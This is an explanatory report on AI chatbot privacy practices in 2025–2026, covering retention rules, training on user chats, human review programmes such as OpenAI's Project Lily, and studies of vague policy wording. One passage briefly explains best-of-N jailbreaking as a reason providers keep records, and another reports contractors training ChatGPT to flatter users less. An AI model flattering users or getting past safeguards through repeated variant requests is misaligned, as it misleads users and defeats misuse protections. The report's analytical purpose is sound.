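OpenAI still checks traffic under zero data retention, the term that kept some API customers out of the order. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated safety systems examine each exchange during processing, but staff cannot review the content. Once OpenAI has sent the answer, only the customer has a copy of the exchange.

The court order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it stopped OpenAI from deleting data but did not require it to record conversations it never stored. Zero data retention removes the period before deletion under a 30-day policy, when a court can intervene, a hacker can break in or the company can change its mind.

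Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises business customers to ask whether "zero" also covers logs, metadata, technical usage data and safety signals, since a provider can delete the text of a conversation and still keep a record that it took place. OpenAI offers zero data retention only to eligible API customers, so private individuals cannot get it. The closest option in ChatGPT is a temporary chat. OpenAI does not train on these chats while they remain temporary, but the 2025 order applied to the copies it keeps for safety.

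### The strongest models in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. Since 9 June, it has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when a customer uses a "covered model", its term for a model whose abilities create a higher risk of misuse. The first covered models were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

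Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping records on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Checking each request and then discarding it would reveal only single odd messages, while a month of records can show that they came in a series. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data extortion, which attackers spread over many sessions.

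By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. The retention rule changed little for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It mattered to organisations that had contracted for zero data retention, but they could limit its effect by allowing storage in one workspace and keeping the old terms in the others.

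When a private user deletes a chat, Anthropic normally keeps it for at most 30 days. Under the rule for covered models, 30 days is the minimum, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and safety investigations or legal duties can extend it. A business that saw "30 days" in both places could easily think they meant the same thing.

Willing reports that customers in finance, health care and law objected and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Her statement that storing such data violates the GDPR is too strong, since the regulation allows a processor to store data for a limited time on a customer's instructions. But many firms have promised their clients that confidential material will stay within systems the firms control, and a month of storage at Anthropic could break those promises.

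OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August 2026 that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer keeps the conversations on its own infrastructure and software checks for patterns across them. If the software finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff don't see the text. The company planned to begin the rollout in September.

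Less than two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar plan, as Axios reported on 1 September in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

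Until that system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible organisations zero data retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but only for their own internal business applications, and it may change or withdraw the offer. A hospital could qualify for a tool that its doctors use, but a chatbot for its patients would need separate terms. As of November 2026, the exception did not include Mythos, and the 30-day minimum remained the default for every covered model. Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1 is therefore overstated.

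Both new systems also change what "zero" means. In 2025 a customer could rely on OpenAI having no stored conversation for a court to preserve. The provider's own systems still hold none when the records sit in the customer's cloud account, but the monitoring now depends on a stored copy, which a court could order the customer to keep or hand over. A bank may find this acceptable because it would know about the order and could contest it, which most ChatGPT users had little chance of doing in May 2025.

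## Training on conversations and human review

A company that stores a conversation can also use it for training, which means building or adjusting an AI model with conversations or other data. Privacy policies often group training with several other activities under a broad purpose such as "to improve our services", though these activities affect the user quite differently.

### Training and its neighbours

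As of November 2026, Anthropic's training notice describes two main steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In post-training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, and the company adjusts the model towards the answers reviewers preferred. Anthropic may use the same material at more than one stage, so a question about a blood test could become text for the model to predict or a prompt whose answers reviewers judge.

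Product analytics is one of four activities that are easy to confuse with training. It measures how people use a service, such as how often they open it and which features they try. The company uses these measurements to decide how to change the product, not to train the model. It can count an upload without knowing that the file was a blood test.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores messages for signs of misuse. Building one from users' chats counts as training on them, but a classifier outputs only scores, so it cannot repeat a user's words to someone else. Anthropic may train on chats that its safety systems flag even if the user has switched training off. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in force from May of that year, allowed the company to use flagged chats to train "internal generative models", which do write text, as well as classifiers.

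Human raters sometimes evaluate a model without changing it, for example to check whether a new version answers better than the old one. This makes little difference to the person who wrote the chat, since a stranger reads it either way and the company can later train on the same ratings.

Personalisation uses the assistant's memory of a user only in that user's later chats. It doesn't change the model's weights, so other users' answers are unaffected. A user who has opted out of training may still have personal details stored in memory, and clearing that memory may not stop their chats from being used for training if they haven't opted out.

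A company can word its policy to separate model training from other purposes. Until July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use chats "to train our models and improve our Services" unless the user opted out. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of versions, the July version replaced this with "to train and improve Anthropic AI models", which makes clear that the opt-out concerns models. But elsewhere the same policy still lists improving the services, doing research and training models as a single purpose.

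### What a full disclosure would contain

To judge the risk of training use, a user needs answers to six questions:

- Which data does the company use? Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of August 2026, is fairly concrete on this. It lists the same material that Anthropic stores with feedback, and adds data from Claude for Chrome, the company's browser tool.
- What happens if the user does nothing?
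- How does the user refuse, and what does refusing cost? Until November 2026, Gemini users could refuse only by giving up their saved history.
- Does refusal reach past chats? The company has to distinguish between chats it has stored, datasets it has already assembled and models it has already trained.
- Who reads the chats? Users need to know whether the readers are employees or contractors and what share of chats they see.
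- What does the company remove first, and how often does the removal fail? Detaching an account name is simple because the name sits in its own field. Finding every personal detail in free text is much harder.

Anthropic lets users opt out of training with an on-off setting, so it is easy to overlook the two exceptions, which cover flagged chats and feedback. Under the July 2026 policy, the company "may" train on ordinary chats but "will" use flagged and reported ones even if the user has opted out.

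### Six companies and 28 documents

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for answers to questions like these in the documents of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, and by some estimates they hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

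The researchers set out to collect the documents a user could reasonably find. They began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links, then opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings. This gave them 28 documents, in their May 2025 versions. They left out model cards because they thought users should not have to search for documents that neither the policy nor the chatbot linked to.

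They then sorted the passages by hand into categories such as retention, sharing and training data. Most categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow when they serve Californians. The team took a few from the GDPR and added its own for practices specific to AI. A second team member reviewed each person's work. The researchers did not use language models for this, because they were worried about errors.

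Their first table covers five practices. "Not specified" means that a company's documents did not address the practice or were ambiguous about it.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
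| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows accounts at 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second table covers eight possible sources of training data for each company, including chats, uploaded documents, uploaded images, feedback, public web pages and data from the company's other products. Of its 48 cells, 23 contain "Yes", 3 contain "No" and 22 contain "Not specified". All eight of Amazon's cells are unspecified, as are 14 of the other 40. Five researchers collected everything the companies linked to and often still could not tell whether a company trained on a given kind of data. For judging disclosure, this seems more important than the finding that made the headlines, that all six companies train on chats by default.

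Where the companies gave details, they differed considerably. Microsoft said it did not train on the contents of uploaded files, and it blurred faces in images before training on them. It was the only company that listed the kinds of personal data it tried to remove from chats, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Meta said it used posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Microsoft used data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements.

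The policies on teenagers varied just as much. Microsoft accepted users under 18 but did not train on their data. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Anthropic did not allow minors but did not check users' ages at sign-up. Since July 2026, it may ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not say whether they trained on teenagers' chats, and King and colleagues concluded that they probably did so by default.

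They also found that nearly every company described some of its data practices only in a secondary document. For OpenAI they needed six documents: the privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not when they revise or add a secondary document. California's rules describe a privacy policy as a comprehensive account of a business's information practices, and the researchers doubt that policies split across documents in this way meet that description.

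### Where the study's text and tables disagree

People who cite the study should know that it contains several contradictions.

| Question | Answer in the text | Answer in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Can Gemini users opt out of training? | Google gives no clear route | Yes |
| Which companies keep data indefinitely? | All six, for some chat data | Amazon, Meta and OpenAI |
| Does Amazon train on chats by default? | Yes | Not specified |
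| Which companies may train on uploaded files? | Amazon, Google and OpenAI | Google and Meta |
| Which may train on uploaded images? | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Meta only, with an explicit "No" for Google |
| Does Amazon accept users under 18? | Yes, from the age of 13 | No |

Some of these reflect real ambiguity in the policies. In 2025, a single Gemini switch controlled both saving and training, so one reader could call it an opt-out and another could say that Google offered no clear one. The separate settings that Google announced in November 2026 should remove this ambiguity.

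Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training. The only relevant statement was a notice in the chat window of its assistant, Nova, which warned that Amazon might review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The researchers relied on this notice in the text but seem to have counted only the written policies in the tables. That would also explain why the text and tables differ on uploaded files, which the notice mentions. The claim that all six companies train on chats by default therefore depends, for Amazon, on one sentence that contains the word "may" and does not describe a default. For the other five, the text and tables agree.

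Part of the difference on retention comes from comparing "some chat data" with chats in general. Even so, the tables treat OpenAI and Anthropic differently, although both companies keep a saved chat until the user deletes it. The text gives Anthropic's period as 30 days for users who have opted out of training. But those 30 days start only when the user deletes the chat, and this was also the case in an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from before the 2025 change. The researchers may have thought the period starts when the user writes the chat, which is an easy mistake to make when a policy gives no start date.

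The answers on images cannot both be right, because a "No" in the table means that the company explicitly rules out the practice. A footnote also gets Anthropic's change backwards. The company moved from opt-in to opt-out, as the paper correctly explains elsewhere. Some confusion is understandable, since "opted out by default" and "opt-out default" mean opposite things.

King and colleagues also assumed that when a company wrote that it "may" train on something, it was doing so unless it explicitly denied it. A user deciding what to type can sensibly make the same assumption because it errs on the side of caution, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies actually did in May 2025. The study is reliable on the five confirmed defaults and on how much the policies left out. A company's current page is a better source on whether it trains on uploaded images.

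### What has changed since May 2025

The study describes the policies as moving targets, and three of the six companies have since given users reason to check them again. Anthropic changed its default before the study appeared, and the first table reflects that change. Google has announced new Gemini settings. The study had noted OpenAI's written provision for human review, and in September 2026 a journalist reported how the company uses it. The findings on Amazon, Meta and Microsoft date from May 2025, so readers should not treat them as a guide to current practice.

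Neither Google's nor Anthropic's change moved towards the study's main recommendation, that lawmakers should require companies to ask before they train on chats. Google made it easier to refuse, but users still have to opt out. Before its change, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that asked first.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

In its May 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless its safety systems flagged them, users reported them, or users explicitly opted in. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024) described this as an "opt-in" approach. At the time, OpenAI trained on consumer chats unless the user objected.

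On 28 August 2025 Anthropic reversed the rule, announcing in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it was "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used" for training. The change applied only to new or resumed chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code on those accounts, and excluded business, government, education and API customers. It also introduced the five-year retention period.

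New users chose whether to allow training when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. According to a news report from the same day, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the window had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it in smaller print, a switch allowing training that was already on. Users could close the window until a deadline, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic first set the deadline at 28 September and later moved it to 8 October.

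Journalists came to opposite conclusions about the same window. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reassured readers that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* (2025) warned that the "Accept" button opted users in by default. Both were right. Users who ignored the window contributed no data and eventually lost access to Claude, but those who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch allowed training, perhaps without noticing.

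Under the definition of an opt-out default, a setting under which a company uses data unless the user acts to stop it, the switch was one. King and colleagues classed it that way, as did Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic has continued to describe the setting differently from one document to the next:

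| Document | How Anthropic describes training on chats |
|---|---|
| Announcement, August 2025 | Users have "the choice to allow" it |
| Log of policy changes, September 2025 | It happens "if you choose to allow us to" |
| Privacy policy, July 2026 | It may happen "unless you opt out" |
| Training notice, November 2026 | It happens where the user "has opted into" it |

The privacy policy, the main legal statement, has the most accurate wording. The other versions are not exactly false, since a user who left the switch on and clicked "Accept" did allow the use in a weak sense. But someone who read only the training notice would reasonably assume that Anthropic trains only on the chats of people who asked to take part, and not on those of people who never changed the setting.

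There is a case for Anthropic's description. Anthropic sent an email and required every existing user to answer the question before continuing, whereas with an ordinary opt-out default, a company changes a line in its policy and most users never learn of it. Stanford HAI therefore seems unfair to call the change "quiet". Users could also change their answer later.

Anthropic's window had permission to train already selected, and the prominent button confirmed it. Two buttons of equal size, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", would have taken each user one click and made the word "choice" accurate. Anthropic would presumably have received less data that way, because few people change a default. Under the GDPR's recitals, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, but this rule may not apply to Anthropic's window. According to Wheeler, the revised policy mentions the company's "legitimate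 interest", a separate legal ground for processing data without consent if people's own interests do not outweigh it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Chats would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and they would make the systems that detect harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The second reason is partly persuasive. Under the earlier rule, the company could already train its detectors on flagged chats. These include harmless conversations that the software flagged by mistake, but not the harmful ones it missed, so a detector trained only on them would keep missing similar ones. This supports using some ordinary chats, but it does not explain why the company needed them from everyone who clicked past a switch, or why it had to keep them for five years. Anthropic's only explanation for the longer period was that it would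 better support model development and safety improvements.

Loizos (2025) reports in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that when she asked the company what had prompted the decision, it referred her to the same announcement. Critics such as King and colleagues argue that developers have already collected most of the available English text on the web, that more websites now block the software that gathers it, and that companies are therefore looking to their own customers for material. Both accounts can be true, because the better models that the company gives as its purpose would also help it compete.

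### Project Lily

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, described leaked internal documents and user prompts from OpenAI. The company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. This is the rating step of post-training, done on real users' questions. The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT not to describe itself as if it were human, and to flatter users less.

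These are sensible aims. Flattery is hard to detect without reading what the user wrote first, because a compliment that suits one conversation may be dangerous in another. A company could pay people to invent test conversations, but these would probably miss much of what people in distress tell a chatbot. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked anything and no access control failed. Human rating is a standard part of training language models, but he finds the size of the programme and its use of real chats new.

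To protect users' privacy, OpenAI hid usernames from the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations and used a model called Privacy Filter to try to remove personal details before the text reached them. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details could still get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI warns on its page for the filter that the model can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

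The filter would probably catch the name and phone number of the woman with the blood test. It might well miss a patient number in a format that only one clinic uses, and it would have to leave the test values, since the contractor could not judge the answer without them. Constantin also reports that reviewers could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live. Contractors may need this to judge whether a personalised answer suited the person, but it restores some of the context that the filter removes. A rare condition, a region and a list of earlier requests may be enough to identify someone without a name.

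King and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the transcripts the contractors shared.

### Where the companies disclose human review

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Cornelißen finds the basis for the review programme in OpenAI's help article on model training. Because the review is part of training, it probably excludes users who have switched training off, although OpenAI's staff may still read their chats for other reasons.

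In May 2025, King and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's documents discussed human review for training and advised users not to enter personal information they would not want others to see. But they found this by collecting six documents. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users do not know people read their chats, though this is only one person's impression. Still, if a company cannot immediately tell a reporter where it informs its users, it is unlikely that many of them have found the information themselves.

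A clearer notice would also need more detail. Few people who read that OpenAI may send portions of their content to outside firms for annotation would expect hundreds of contractors to be reading entire conversations, along with a summary of the user's past requests. In Europe, the duty to inform that the Court of Justice described in 2025 applies to OpenAI as well as Google. If OpenAI relies on a help page to meet that duty, the page has to inform people when they type, and courts may have to decide whether it does.

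Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company said this applies to users who switch the setting on and that it removes account identifiers first. The phrase "switch on" again fits the training notice better than the 2025 window, where the setting was already on.

As of August 2026, Anthropic's help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that the company detaches chats from the user's ID before any review, limits access to a "small number of personnel involved in model training", and uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". It also advises users to be careful with health records, financial details and passwords. This implies that people read some chats. The page does not make clear whether "personnel" includes contractors or how many people have access, and unlike OpenAI's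 page for its filter, it does not warn that the tools can miss sensitive data.

Google has the plainest notice of the three. It tells users in Gemini that people review some saved chats. In the 2025 version of its privacy hub, Google asked users not to enter confidential information or anything they "would not want a reviewer to see". Its current notice also mentions the contractors, so Gemini users can learn about human review without relying on a leaked document.

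Google does not disclose how many chats "some" covers, and Anthropic's "small number of personnel" refers to the number of readers, not how much they read. OpenAI's contractors are the only group whose approximate size is public, and that figure came from 404 Media.

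## Vague wording and the estimate of risk

A user who reads that Google's reviewers see "some" chats cannot work out how likely a stranger is to read hers. Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and silence in a policy can each cause this problem, and the fix depends on which fault is present.

### Four faults in policy wording

A clause is vague when nobody outside the company can tell exactly what it covers. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 2013 policy in which the American bookseller Barnes & Noble told customers that it collected personal information "as necessary, to administer our business". The familiar phrase "as long as we need it" is similarly vague about how long a company keeps data.

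An ambiguous clause has two or more distinct meanings. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which compares successive versions of AI providers' policies, gives an example from OpenAI. In September 2022, OpenAI told users that "certain actions you take may be visible to other users of the Service". This could mean that others see what a user chooses to publish, or that they might see things the user never meant to share. OpenAI removed the statement and later restored it with examples, such as sharing a ChatGPT conversation, which suggest the harmless meaning. Even legal experts often cannot agree on what a policy means, according to *Fighting the Fog* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2021). *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, which compares how experts, knowledgeable readers and typical users interpret policies, points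 out that the American system of notice and choice is legitimate only if users can understand the notices.

A general clause is clear and true but covers too much. In 2015 the messaging service Snapchat told users that it might "access, review, screen, delete your content at any time and for any reason". That wording covers both the removal of illegal images and idle browsing by staff. Bhatia and Breaux (2018) report in *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals* that some users said they had deleted their accounts over the clause.

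Omissions are easiest to notice when a company deletes a sentence from its policy. The French AI company Mistral used to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify user data before training on it. On 27 May 2025, it deleted that vague promise, along with a warning that personal data in a user's question could reappear in the answer. Someone reading the new version could not tell whether Mistral had changed how it handled data or only the wording of its policy.

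In August 2026 the website Cybernews reported that 42% of 500 AI companies did not mention training on user data in their privacy policies, and that another 21% gave only vague explanations (Chen, 2026, *63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training, Cybernews Finds*). The word "hide" in the title goes too far, since some of the companies that did not mention training may not train on user data at all, though their users have no way of knowing whether they do.

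Policies give at least as little detail about retention. Tao and colleagues analysed the main policies of nine AI providers. By August 2025, seven of these policies described a retention period, but only Mistral's tied a period to a particular kind of data. Bhatia and Breaux found a similar lack of detail in the policies of five American retailers. Of the 281 descriptions of data practices they identified, 19 concerned retention, and only one of those stated how long the data was kept.

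### Three ways to measure wording

The simplest measure of vagueness is the share of sentences that contain a hedging word, such as "might" or "sometimes":

hedging share = sentences with at least one hedging word ÷ all sentences

A second measure, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. Long sentences and long words raise it:

reading grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

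Neither formula gives more weight to worse hedges. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) calculates such weights. The researchers listed 40 vague terms from 15 privacy policies in four groups: conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). Words of possibility made up 71% of all the vague terms in the policies. They then showed people pairs of statements that differed only in these terms, asked which was clearer, and used a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a weight for each combination of groups. "May" or a similar word alone has a weight of 2.865. Adding a generalisation, as in "may generally", raises the weight to 4.045, and adding a condition, as in "may, as needed", lowers it to 1.864.

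Reidenberg and colleagues used the weights to score whole policies. They counted every statement that a company collects, keeps, shares or uses some kind of information, and gave clear statements a weight of zero:

vagueness score = sum of the weights ÷ number of statements

The clause "We may keep your conversations for as long as necessary to provide and improve our services" is one sentence with two listed terms, "may" and "necessary", so its hedging share is 1 out of 1. It has 16 words and 26 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 9.8 (6.24 + 19.18 − 15.59), so a 15-year-old could read it. Its vagueness score is 1.86 because its one statement about data includes a word of possibility ("may") and a condition ("as long as necessary").

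The sentence "We keep your conversations for as long as we need them" gives the user no more information than the first clause, but it scores very well on all three measures. It contains none of the 40 terms, its hedging share and vagueness score are both zero, and its reading grade is 3.7.

The weights record how vague a phrase feels, which may differ from how much a reader can work out from it. People found "may" clearer with a condition attached, presumably because "as necessary" sounds like a limit, although the company decides what is necessary. Reidenberg and colleagues also divide the weights to call one combination "twice as vague" as another. In the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model, however, only the difference between two weights is meaningful, and it determines the odds that a reader will pick one phrase over the other. On that reading, the gap between 4.045 and 1.864 means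 that about 90% of readers would find "may generally" vaguer than "may, as needed". The scores are therefore safer for ranking policies than for measuring how many times vaguer one is than another.

### AI providers' policies from 2021 to 2025

Tao and colleagues made the largest measurement of AI providers' policies so far. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They calculated the share of hedged wording in the policies and their reading grade, then compared the results with figures from earlier studies of ordinary websites and software.

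| Measure | AI providers | General software |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a hedging word | 0.81 in 2023, 0.76 in 2024, 0.75 in 2025 | 0.72 in 2021 |
| Median reading grade | 14.8 in 2023, 15.7 in 2024 and 2025 | 13.2 in 2019 |
| Average length in words | 3,346 across all versions | 2,178 in 2019 |

A reading grade of 15.7 corresponds to the last years of a university degree. The share of hedged sentences fell slightly after 2023, but the policies got longer, and the average number of hedging words per policy rose from around 200 to around 300.

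The figures for AI providers probably describe the texts accurately. The evidence that these policies are vaguer than those of other software is weaker, because it is a gap of three percentage points between two studies with different samples. Tao and colleagues describe the older figures as a baseline from before the era of chatbots, not a control group. AI providers' policies are 54% longer than the 2019 average, but only about 5% longer than those of popular software in 2018, which were about 3,200 words long. OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 74 versions, and the sample includes no versions from Google or Meta because Tao and colleagues left out their main policies, which cover the whole company.

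The hedging share also counts words regardless of their function. Tao and colleagues describe their list as adjectives and adverbs but give "might" as an example, so "may" presumably counts too. "You may delete your account at any time" would then count as vague, although it gives the user a right. So would "a reviewer may read your chat", which is accurate if the company reviews a random sample. The measure also treats a sentence with five hedges the same as a sentence with one.

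Some general terms also become precise a few words later. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASH*, call this "false vagueness". "Information" is broad, but "information such as your email address" is much narrower. Their software places 8,229 privacy terms in a hierarchy from broad to specific, scores each sentence from 0 to 100, and lowers the score of a broad term when the policy explains it. The score therefore measures generality rather than hedging. The software may also detect vagueness that readers overlook. People in a small test found a promise not to sell or rent "personal data to third parties for marketing purposes" fairly clear, but the software scored it as very vague. A legal expert agreed with the software's score because the company had not defined "personal data" or "marketing purposes".

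### Whether regulation makes policies clearer

Reidenberg and colleagues scored 20 American policies to find out whether regulation reduces vagueness. Ten came from companies with no specific duty to publish a notice. Five came from members of Safe Harbor, a former US-EU agreement that set out which topics a notice had to cover. The other five came from banks that used a model form whose wording eight federal agencies had approved.

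The banks averaged 0.52, the Safe Harbor companies 1.20 and the unregulated companies 1.47. The paper prints 1.36 for the unregulated companies, but the individual scores show that its row of averages is shifted by one column. The correction slightly strengthens the findings that rules help and that prescribed wording helps more than a prescribed list of topics.

The order is different for retention, where the unregulated companies averaged 1.34 and the Safe Harbor companies 1.07 once the slipped row is corrected. Among the banks, Citigroup and PNC did not mention retention, Bank of America and Capital One each scored 2.87, and only JP Morgan was clear. PNC still had the best overall score of all 20 companies because the vagueness score does not count missing topics. Reidenberg and colleagues record those in a separate completeness score, so quoting only the vagueness score leaves them out.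 Twenty policies are also too few to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between banks and shops.

Later studies found smaller effects. Chen and colleagues examined 95 policies written under California's privacy law and found that businesses interpreted its definitions differently. A survey of 364 Californians showed that these differences made it harder for people to understand what a business did with their data. Zhou and colleagues scored 75,145 policies from 2016 to 2025. The average policy grew from 60 to 67 sentences, and companies added explanations most often in the two years after the GDPR took effect, but the average vagueness score fell only from 82.13 to 81.99. About half of all revisions made a policy clearer. European law requires a clear notice but lets each company write its own, whereas the American banks could copy a sentence that regulators had already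 tested.

### How readers respond to vague wording

In vignette surveys by Bhatia and colleagues, people accepted less risk and became less willing to share their information as the number of vague terms increased. Each person read short scenarios that differed in one or more details and said how willing they would be to share. Bhatia and Breaux later found that people perceived less risk when a statement gave the purpose of a practice and the conditions under which it would happen. Both studies relied on what people said they would do in imagined situations and did not observe their behavior.

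Other results suggest that wording makes little difference. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed Americans excerpts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw vague wording, some of which courts had judged insufficient to inform users, and the other half saw explicit wording. One test, on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails, had 1,441 participants, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Many read the excerpts closely. They considered the practices intrusive but generally thought that agreeing to the policy permitted these practices, whichever wording they had seen.

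These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Vague wording may make readers warier of sharing without making them think the company lacks permission. This benefits companies, since users who have read a vague policy may never think of complaining. It also means that explicit wording in Strahilevitz and Kugler's cases helped mostly in court, where judges distinguished between the two versions.

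Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether better presentation makes privacy notices more effective. They created an online survey about risky sexual behaviour and showed each person one of six versions of the same privacy notice, or a blank screen. The best version had clear titles, concrete examples, an easy-to-read font and a statement that the researchers would sell the answers and pass them to insurers. Better presentation changed neither people's understanding nor what they disclosed, and even the group with the blank screen was satisfied. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, so the two circulated their design before collecting the data. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on layout but weaker evidence about specificity, because all six notices described the same practices.

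Numbers seem to have more effect than layout. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) tested explanations of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that the results reveal little about any one person. Companies rarely explain epsilon, the setting that determines how strong the protection is. In a survey of 963 people, explanations that gave the odds of exposure worked better than those that left epsilon out. People who learned about epsilon were more willing to share their data, and their willingness depended on how strong the protection was.

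*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared a known risk with an uncertain one in an experiment with 610 people and small real payments. Each person could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or let an AI system use personal details to choose a basket worth 35. If the details leaked, a pricing program would charge the person 30 coins more in the next stage. Half the participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the others only that it was between 10% and 50%. To separate dislike of losing money from dislike of losing privacy, the researchers had some groups face a lottery with the same chances and surcharge but no leak.

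With a 30% risk, the AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average. Even at 50% it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket, so nobody could expect to lose money by choosing it. When people knew the risk was 30%, about half chose the AI basket, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they knew only a range with the same average risk, 56% chose it in the lottery group, 42% when their preferences might leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income might leak. The result for preferences is only just statistically significant, but the result for the more sensitive details is solid.

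Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. Those who had used the AI system offered 17.7 coins on average, more than the 15 coins the label could have been worth to them. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay for certainty. However, bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would have averaged 15.

A vague retention clause makes it even harder for users to estimate their risk than a range does. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) studied 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health support and found that opaque policies added to their confusion. One asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a fictional character, and another left out names and dates. Eleven took no precautions, some because they trusted the company and some because they thought precautions were futile. *Engagement-Optimized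 Care* (2026), which also studied people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that those who knew more about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of what Anthropic stated about privacy at the time. Their choice depended on that statement, and Anthropic has since changed its rules on training.

A short promise to forget may put users at ease while a copy of their messages remains. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), people talked to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a stranger who would not remember them or as a companion who would. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. The researchers logged every message in both groups for debugging and word counts, though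 they did not read them. The participants' comfort depended on what the chatbot told them about its memory, and they could not see the log. This is a reason to want specific statements that someone can check.

### What a user can infer from a retention clause

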